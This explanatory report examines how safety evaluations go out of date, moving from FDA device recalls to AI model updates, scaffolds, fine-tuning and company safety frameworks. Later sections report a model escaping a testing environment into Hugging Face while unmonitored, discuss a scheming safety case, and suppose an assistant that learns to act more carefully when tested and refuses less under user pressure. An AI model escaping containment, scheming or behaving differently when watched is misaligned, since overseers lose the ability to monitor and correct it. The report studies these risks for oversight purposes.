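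A device was slightly less likely to be recalled if its newest predicate was older, with recall probability falling 0.8 percentage points per standard deviation of age. Old predicates may be common in fields where designs have stabilized, or they may have stayed in use because they work. Either way, the finding counts against a simple age limit. A predicate with 20 years of good results can support a clearance better than one from last year with none, and a recall for a design flaw is a reason to doubt a predicate of any age.

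MedTech Dive reported that Kadakia and colleagues called for stronger safeguards on the choice of predicate, while Everhart and colleagues said regulators would need to weigh several factors before changing the rules.

### Why the FDA dropped a ten-year limit

In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of cleared devices that relied on older predicates, starting with those more than ten years old, to encourage manufacturers to choose newer ones. After reading public comments, it decided that age alone was a poor test of a predicate. An old implant may have long-term safety data that a new one lacks, but for a device that contains software, a recent predicate is more likely to have modern security features.

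The 2023 draft instead recommends predicates that were tested with well-established methods, have performed safely in use, have no unresolved safety problems, and have had no design-related recall. The last condition doesn't rule out devices recalled for reasons that have little to do with their design, such as a packaging error. If every available predicate has a known problem, the manufacturer should explain how the new device addresses it.

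These are only recommendations. The FDA still lists the document as "under construction" in its planned guidance, and a binding rule against recalled predicates would need a change in the law.

### Recalls of devices with clinical trials

One possible remedy is to require direct clinical evidence for each device, as premarket approval does. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2026) examined recalls of 193 such devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) a Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years.

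*Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that the main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months, so many problems had no time to appear. About 72% of the recalls had causes that dated from before approval, most often in the design. These recalls happened because people had learned more about the devices, not because the devices had deteriorated.

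Class I recalls were more common among devices whose main study had no control group (33.3%) than among those with a concurrent control group (6.3%). Most other features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls, so a regulator could not have used them to identify the devices that would fail. Mooghali and colleagues conclude that monitoring after approval is critical.

The 35.2% figure does not mean that approval is a weaker assurance than clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared ones and 7.3 times the rate of high-risk recalls. But approved devices are riskier to begin with, and a fault in a heart valve is more likely to lead to a serious recall than a fault in a thermometer. A high recall rate can also mean that devices are being monitored closely. Even among cleared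 devices, the rate varies with the type of product. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for only 6.2% of devices in that field.

### AI-enabled devices

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, mostly through 510(k) and many of them to help doctors read medical scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the 950 had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

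Because some devices had many recalls, the share of devices recalled shows the timing better than the number of recalls. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two years, and about 0.9% a year in the two after that. In the worked example with certificates, the chance of a flaw rises steadily with age. Here, the risk of a recall was highest when the clearance was newest, probably because early users found faults that had been there from the start. Several years of use without a recall are therefore some reassurance about the original product, but not about later changes in the product or in the patients it is used on.

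Many AI devices reach the market with little published clinical evidence. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for 903 devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and gave no information either way for the rest. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials. Fewer than a third of the studies gave results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age group, so a hospital with unusually old patients would often have no figures for them.

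*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 903 devices to test whether missing evidence was associated with more recalls. The median time to recall was 458 days.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
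| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The raw difference is large, but it shrinks after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no earlier safety reports, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Devices that combined software with hardware had over four times the recall rate of software alone. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with 2.8 times the odds of recall for devices without clinical validation. Forty-three recalled devices are too few to determine how much of the link is due to the missing studies.

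Predicates also matter for AI devices. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information from the FDA's summaries of 1,227 AI devices. Devices whose main predicate had a recall received their first report of a malfunction or injury at 6.5 times the rate of other devices. Devices with clinical testing received theirs at 0.43 times the rate of devices without it. Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The model was about 80% accurate on most of the items it extracted, and a popular product line will produce more reports simply because more people use it.

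### When patients or equipment change

An AI device can become less accurate even when its software does not change. Windecker and colleagues distinguish changes in the patients, such as an ageing local population, from changes in the equipment, such as a new scanner. The recall studies do not measure these losses of accuracy, because a recall usually concerns a fault in the product, and a program that does badly at one hospital may work well everywhere else.

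A program's flags can become less reliable in a new setting because fewer patients there have the disease. Suppose a program detects 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of flagged patients have it. If the hospital starts using the program for general screening, where 2% have the disease, about 16% of flagged patients do. The two accuracy figures in the clearance documents remain true, but a doctor who still assumes that a flagged patient probably has the disease will usually be wrong.

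A new scanner could change the accuracy figures themselves, and a hospital would notice only if it ran its own check. For the usual 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%, it would need about 85 patients whose disease other tests had confirmed. The specialist clinic would see that many among about 430 patients. The screening programme would need more than 4,000, and it would also have to follow up patients the software had classified as healthy. A large hospital could do this in a few months, but a small one might never collect enough cases.

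The clearance can therefore do more harm at the large hospital, which may skip a check that would have worked.

### Security patches

Medical devices also need security updates, and a manufacturer may hesitate to issue one if it thinks the update needs a new clearance. The 510(k) rules treat only some modified devices as new devices. The FDA has separate guidance on which software changes need a submission, and it generally does not require one for a change made only to strengthen security. Manufacturers can also agree on some AI updates with the FDA in advance.

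The rule is therefore looser than the one for validated encryption modules. If manufacturers or hospitals delay patches to protect a clearance, they are often following a rule that does not exist. Some cases are harder, because an update that fixes a security hole may also change how the device treats patients.

The recall studies cannot show how often this happens. Lee and colleagues, for example, left out software updates that were not labeled as recalls, and a patch that never arrived does not appear in recall records. The expected loss from waiting is easier to estimate. In the earlier model of a known flaw, attackers have a 1% chance of success each month, and an untested patch has an expected loss of 2. If a manufacturer submits the patch and waits the minimum of 90 days, users face an expected loss of about 3. A six-month wait raises it to 5.9. The delay is worthwhile only if the patch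 is more likely to injure a patient than in this model, which is plausible for a pacemaker and less so for a program that files scans.

### What patients would have had instead

Without clearance, a device stays off the market, and patients get another treatment or none. The metal hip compares badly with the alternative because ordinary hip replacements already worked well. The comparison is less clear for mesh used to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop against the wall of the vagina.

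Mersilene was a mesh for repairing hernias, and nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor. According to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, it was nevertheless the predicate for the ProteGen sling, which in turn supported the clearance of later pelvic meshes. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* describes how ProteGen left the market as complications increased, while the later meshes stayed. In 2016 the FDA moved meshes for prolapse repair through the vagina into class III.

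Instead of mesh, women could have had a repair with their own tissue. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* reviews the trials that compared the two. In one trial of 389 women, treatment had succeeded after a year in 61% of those with mesh and 35% of those with a tissue repair, but the mesh caused more injuries and bleeding. A later review of several trials found that women with mesh needed less repeat surgery for prolapse but were 2.4 times as likely to need another operation of some kind. About 8% of women with mesh needed surgery because it had become exposed.

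These figures do not clearly show that the clearance was worse than none, because some women would accept a higher risk of another operation for a better chance of a cure. But a woman who took FDA clearance as evidence that the mesh was safe in the pelvis could not weigh those risks and benefits properly, and neither could her surgeon until the trial results appeared.

Mesh slings for urinary incontinence, which the FDA cleared by the same route, have done better. *Reconstructive Surgery of the Female Genital, Urethral, and Anal Tract* reports that over 80% of patients were cured or improved in studies lasting more than ten years, with the mesh becoming exposed in 5% to 10%. If the FDA had required long trials before any pelvic mesh was sold, some women with prolapse would have avoided a second operation, but many women with incontinence would have waited years for an effective treatment.

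## AI systems: what makes a safety evaluation stop applying

A hospital's AI program mostly stays the same between updates, and its manufacturer may need the FDA's permission for a major one. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can usually change it at any time without telling customers, and customers add their own instructions, tools and training. Any of these changes can make a safety evaluation stop applying. An evaluation can also stop applying because testing methods have improved or because its test no longer distinguishes strong models from weak ones.

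### The model behind the name changes

Customers usually reach a commercial model over the internet, using software that sends the provider requests naming the model. Some names are aliases, which stand for whatever version the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has moved the name to several newer versions. An evaluation of deepseek-chat from May 2024 therefore describes a model that the name no longer refers to.

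*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well nine providers let outsiders follow such changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two publicly listed which version each alias currently stood for. Seven published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in the safety documents. Six also had terms of service that could discourage outside testing, including by customers. The study measured what providers disclose, not how often they change their models.

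Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked directly for changes in models served through APIs. Before a language model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could choose, and some providers reveal the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so they looked for shifts in the average that were too large to be chance. They found 37 likely changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints.

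Fireworks and Chutes, two companies that host models, made about 2.2 and 0.8 changes a year per endpoint, respectively. If changes arrive at a steady rate, an endpoint has about an 11% chance of going a year without one at Fireworks and 45% at Chutes. New hardware can also shift the probabilities, so a change is not necessarily a flaw. If one change in ten introduces a serious flaw, then with the other figures from the worked example, a certificate would be worth trusting for about 4.6 months at Fireworks and nearly 13 months at Chutes.

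Hourly monitoring by this method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 or more for two older methods. A customer can cheaply find out that something has changed, but not whether the new version is less safe. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and on one large marketplace for AI models, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach did so.

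Changes can also be accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests while the endpoint stayed the same.

A new version's effect on safety can be hard to measure, even when the developer announces the release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But the later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

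### The weights stay the same but the system changes

A model's weights are the numbers developers set by training it. Users deal with a larger system, which includes standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation, the tools it can use, its memory of earlier sessions and filters on its answers. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered instructions on the social network X three times. Chauvin and colleagues recount that the company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and that the third came from a bad update. No one would have foreseen these incidents by evaluating the weights alone.

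Many products also put a model inside a scaffold, software that divides up a task, calls tools and feeds the results back to the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reviews evidence that the scaffold affects safety. Rosser and Foerster improved safety by 79.4% by searching for safer ways to arrange several models working together. In another study, covering 750 tasks for robots and similar systems, the arrangement affected safety more than the choice of model did. Other researchers found that longer written reasoning made 13 models less safe. A product with a new scaffold can therefore be more or less safe than its old evaluation indicated.

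A safety evaluation can also stop applying when a model is allowed more computing for each answer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies this measure to models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about three minutes. In METR's software tests, where models can reason at length and use tools, the best models had reached about five hours by January 2026. The tasks are different, so the ratio between the two figures means little, but an evaluation with written reasoning switched off is still a poor guide to the same model with it on.

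Memory can change a system gradually without anyone altering a setting. Mirto and colleagues point out that in classical software testing, engineers expect to establish correctness before release, while an AI agent can drift as its memory and the work around it change.

### A customer fine-tunes the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, such as a company's past conversations with its customers. The developer's evaluation describes the model before this training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, explains that training that improves a model's skills can also weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests, because the same weights hold both.

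Very little training can change a model's output. Chauvin and colleagues trained five small open models on ordinary conversations, then checked whether their responses to an unrelated prompt, the letter "x", had changed. They could detect the effect of a single training step on one conversation. Changes were harder to detect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training only a small set of added weights. The experiments measured changes in output, which may not affect safety.

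The company that fine-tunes the model is in a good position to check whether the safety evaluation still applies, because it knows the model has changed and can run the same safety test on both versions. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 5%, it would need about 590 test questions for each version, which takes little work if a computer can mark the answers. A company that skips this check because the developer has published a system card may well be worse off than if it had never seen the card. The company's customers would find it harder to check, because they may know only the name of the original model.

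### Testers find better ways to draw out an ability

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test is able to do it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. Even if it fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate under those conditions could be as high as 26% by the usual 95% standard, and a better set-up could raise it further. Developers nevertheless use such failures as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Some of these rest on the claim that a model cannot do a particular harmful thing.

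AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, shows how much the time limit can matter. It simulates a well-defended company network. AISI spent five months building it and, unlike in its earlier tests, planted no weakness for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while the two newer Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models' safeguards against cyberattacks were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start.

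GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 of computing. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least six of the 11 runs as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, so the same limit would probably have affected it much less.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more reassuring on one point. In Irregular's tests, the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Irregular and AISI may mean different things by a hardened target, and the extra access may have helped the model in AISI's test. But anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as proof that GPT-6 Astra could not break into a well-defended network would have had to reconsider after AISI's, even if the model was the same in both tests.

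### The test itself gets old

Test questions can leak into the training data of later models, which may then reproduce memorized answers. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous skills, and safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The second error is more serious for someone relying on the result.

A test also becomes less useful when models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to attack software. A commentary, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. The two scores are not enough to tell whether the model had seen some of the older flaws in its training data or the newer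 flaws are harder to exploit.

When scores are near the maximum, a large difference in ability can look small. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

METR had a similar problem with its software tests. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said with any confidence whether the model exceeded it.

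Harder tests are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two skilled people on each of 50 new tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

An outdated safety test misleads people when they run it again on a newer model and treat a reassuring score as fresh evidence. Its original results do not become false when the test becomes outdated.

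### The system learns while people use it

Developers currently freeze a model's weights before evaluating and releasing it, so conversations with users do not alter them. Under continual learning, a model would keep updating its weights during use. Oxford AIGI illustrates the risk with a hypothetical coding assistant that learns whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Some people who object to a refusal have good reasons, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns that giving way usually satisfies people, it will refuse less and less. After six months, the original evaluation of its refusals could be wrong even though nobody had attacked the assistant or decided to change it.

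Repeating the evaluation might not solve the problem, because the assistant could learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully in them. The damage would also be hard to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document that a system has stored to look up later, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove one harmful behaviour from a model's weights.

This remains a prediction about future products. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that continual learning had not reached the most advanced models and was probably still some way off. Its example shows how an evaluation could go out of date, but not how quickly. A buyer can ask whether a model's weights change during use. If they do not, continual learning is no reason to doubt the model's evaluation.

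### An age check that stopped working

*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, November 2026) shows several of these problems in a single task. The study tested whether AI models can recognise a child from a voice recording. Young children tend to talk to AI systems instead of typing, and a system's safeguards for children start only if it recognises that the user is a child.

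The researchers used recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 and 250 schoolchildren aged about 8 to 11. They gave clips of about 6 or 30 seconds to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. For each clip, they asked three times whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. Every child was under 13, so any "yes" was wrong. The age-check laws they reviewed set no acceptable error rate, so they chose limits of 5% for the over-13 question and 1% for the over-18 question.

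Between 2.5% and 42.5% of answers put a child's age over 13, depending on the model and the type of recording. Only 3 of the 12 combinations met the 5% limit. Even when few answers are wrong, many children can get through by retrying. In the tests with background noise, 6.1% of Gemini's answers were wrong, but it rated 67.9% of the children as over 13 at least once in 27 tries.

While measuring these rates, the researchers found faults that produced no error message. A software library that sent recordings to Gemini was encoding them twice, so the model received unreadable data. Gemini still returned confident age estimates for 70 of 84 clips and described young children as having mature adult voices. The average estimate was 36.8 years, while the children's average age was 7.4. For one seven-year-old, the estimate was 48 with the faulty version of the library and 7 with a later version.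 The researchers spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise, before they found the fault by comparing the data the two versions sent.

In May 2026, during the study, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. The new model refused the over-13 question on all 924 attempts, and the over-18 question just as often. When the researchers asked for an age, it sometimes replied by asking for the clip they had already sent, so another technical fault may have been involved. The effect of the replacement is also hard to measure because, on the clips both models received, the old model had already refused the over-13 question 94% of the time. The old model had answered almost every question about the schoolchildren, but the researchers never gave those recordings to the new one.

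How these refusals affect children depends on what a product does when a speaker's age is unknown. If it treats the speaker as a child, gpt-audio wrongly passes 0% of the children as over 13. If it treats the speaker as an adult, gpt-audio wrongly passes 100% of them. Neither result shows whether gpt-audio can estimate a speaker's age.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model classified the same speaker as over 18 but not over 13. On one set of recordings, Nemotron classified the speaker as over 13 in 39.5% of clips, but estimated an age above 13 in only 8.9% of them. When the researchers counted a speaker as over 13 only if both answers agreed, the error rate fell below 3% in 10 of the 12 combinations.

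Of these faults, the replacement of OpenAI's model most clearly shows how an evaluation goes out of date. An evaluation that used the faulty library would have been wrong from the start, but a product that passed with a working library could fail later if its developer switched to a faulty one. The contradictions show that an evaluation based on a single yes-or-no question is too narrow even on the day of the test.

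Stewart and colleagues call certification "perishable" because it describes one endpoint on one date, and the company building the product does not control that endpoint. They recommend that compliance claims name the endpoint and the date. They also recommend that companies repeat the test on a schedule and test the whole path from the recording to the answer, not just the model.

The study describes a California law that requires some businesses either to estimate users' ages or to give every user the protections meant for children. Suppose a company chose to estimate ages because the old model had passed a test, and its product treats users as adults when the model refuses to estimate their age. After switching to the new model, the company could expose more children to adult material than a company that had no evaluation and protected everyone.

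The study included no teenagers or adults, so it cannot show how often these models would mistake an adult for a child. Real products may also combine a voice check with account history or identity documents. (The corresponding author owns shares in Google's parent company and used to work at Google.)

### How fast general conclusions age

Conclusions about what AI in general can do go out of date faster than an evaluation of one fixed model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

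The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current rate.

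Forecasts can go out of date within weeks. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low.

Models beat AISI's tests just as quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two other models had broken into Zero Energy. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

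By December, it was wrong to conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that AI could not break into a well-defended network, because GPT-6 Astra had succeeded. The failures are still good evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol itself can do in that test, if OpenAI has not changed the model. METR's trend likewise comes from comparing newer models with older ones, and does not show that any single model improved after its release.

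A company's assessment of its own network can become outdated even if its systems stay the same, because attackers can switch to a newer model. A company that decided in the spring that attackers using AI could not get in should therefore check again.

### Fixed versions and old warnings

A safety evaluation of a fixed model can stay valid for a long time if people keep using the model in the tested configuration. A user can ensure this by downloading an open model and running a private copy, which the developer cannot alter, with the same instructions, tools and supporting software. A customer using a model on a provider's servers can request a specific dated version and watch for changes. Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored showed no change in over four months. The provider can still retire the version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o Audio Preview, but the customer will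 notice if requests stop working. Even if the model stays fixed, a finding that it cannot do something can become outdated, because someone may find a better way to draw out the ability.

Findings that an AI system is dangerous can also go out of date. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives two examples from health research. An Oxford University study found that AI often gave wrong health advice, but its participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time of the article, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. A study led by a Brown University researcher warned that using AI for therapy may breach ethical standards, but it tested models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, many of which newer models had since replaced.

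None of this shows that the newer chatbots are safe. In the Oxford study, most of the bad advice resulted from how people asked their questions, and a better model might not fix that. Someone deciding whether to trust a current chatbot with a health question needs a study of ordinary people using that chatbot.

In the worked example, believing an old warning does less damage than believing an old assurance. An unnecessary check on a freshly certified product wastes 8, while trusting a two-year-old certificate loses 29.4 more than checking. But an old warning can do much more harm when people can't check the product and can only avoid it. For example, a patient who cannot see a doctor may go untreated if they ignore sound advice from a current chatbot because an older one did badly.

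## How AI companies, customers and regulators use old evaluations

AI developers usually publish a safety evaluation when they release a model, and people keep using the evaluation for months. The developer may use it to decide how thoroughly to test the next version. Customers may use it to decide whether to build a product on the model, and governments may use it to decide whether to restrict the model.

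### When OpenAI and Anthropic test again

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of them needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them even during development.

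Under this framework, OpenAI tests every major new model it plans to release. It also retests an existing model if it changes the conditions of use so much that the old report no longer reasonably applies, for example by letting customers fine-tune the model. A small update needs testing only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in ability.

A footnote allows OpenAI to apply a model's evaluation results to versions made from it. If a model stayed below the High threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, and most such versions are probably no more dangerous than the original. But the surest way to find an unexpected increase is to test for it, so the rule works well only if OpenAI also runs a quick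 check on each version.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. The exemption has since narrowed as models have improved. Fortune (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The footnote's exemption does not cover cyberattack tests for versions derived from that model.

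OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, adds a review every six months, in which OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI also promises an earlier update if something such as further training, a new use or a serious incident has seriously undermined its reasons for accepting the risks.

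Six months is fairly short by the standards of the worked example. If the issuer retested the product and renewed the certificate every six months, users who trusted it at face value would lose 7.7 on average, compared with 10 for users with no certificate. But OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether to update, and if it decides not to, the old evidence stays in place. The first exception also considers only the model's abilities. If customers connected an unchanged model to more sensitive systems, OpenAI would have to notice this and use its rule on earlier updates.

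OpenAI treats reassuring results with some caution. Under both frameworks, a single attempt to measure a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full new assessment of a model if it was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and better ways of drawing out its abilities had accumulated. The second condition is useful because it also covers improvements in how people use a model whose weights haven't changed. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, so this rule may no longer apply.

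All 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a procedure for updating the policy, but a company can revise its policy every year and still rely on an old evaluation.

### Google DeepMind's assumption between tests

Google DeepMind applies some evaluation results to models it has not yet built. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without better safeguards, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes this rule, which appears in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

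The gap between the two thresholds must cover the progress made between tests. Suppose the critical level were a time horizon of 20 hours and the alert threshold 10 hours, with tests every six months. A model just under 10 hours would not set off the alert. If time horizons doubled every seven months, a new model six months later would reach about 18 hours, still below the critical level. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach about 32 hours. To make the gap large enough at that pace, the company would have to lower the alert threshold to about 6.3 hours or test every 3.6 months.

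DeepMind does not define its levels by time horizon, and its models may not follow the general trend. But any fixed margin can become too small if progress speeds up. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card dates from 2025, and Google may have changed its thresholds or testing interval since. Anyone relying on the rule should look for it in the card of the model they are using.

The external review examined a 2025 safety case for the same model. In that safety case, DeepMind's researchers argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reason that to do so, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and understand its own situation well enough. They use tests to argue that the model does not have both abilities.

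Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They recommend that developers state how long a safety case is valid and justify that period. They were particularly concerned about this case because situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make an AI product more useful, so Google is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what model behaviour would invalidate it.

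This is a strong objection to applying the case to later models. It is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, because Google's work on a successor does not give the older model new abilities. But someone could connect the older model to better tools, and the reviewers could not tell whether the case covered tools and memory or only the language model.

Some of the reviewers' other objections would apply even to a new safety case. They doubt that causing severe harm takes exceptional stealth, and cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. That loss required no concealment. The reviewers also found it unclear whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or meant it only as research, in which case its age made no difference to that decision.

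OpenAI has adopted something close to the reviewers' proposal. When it accepts a model's risks, it must record its reasons and any foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. These validity conditions would be very useful to customers, but the framework does not expressly commit OpenAI to publishing them.

### The model that nobody was monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment. One unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

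OpenAI had skipped a precaution because it underestimated the model's capabilities. The monitoring software checks a model's internal activity at every token, is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing needed. Suppose an escape would cost ten times as much as the computing for a training run, and monitoring would prevent it. Monitoring is then worth its cost if the chance of an escape is above 2%. A company that estimated the chance at 1% would skip it. If the true chance was 5%, the company's expected loss would be two and a half times the cost of monitoring.

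Of these cases, this one comes closest to real harm from an outdated AI evaluation, but Pachocki's explanation does not show that an old evaluation was to blame. OpenAI may have judged the model by earlier models' results. Or it may have tested this model and got a misleading result, in which case the evidence was wrong from the start.

OpenAI has since required this monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. The rule works only if someone first estimates the new model's capability correctly. Constantin also reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

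OpenAI also revised its assessment of Astra before releasing it. In August, the company thought the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and paused work on it. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

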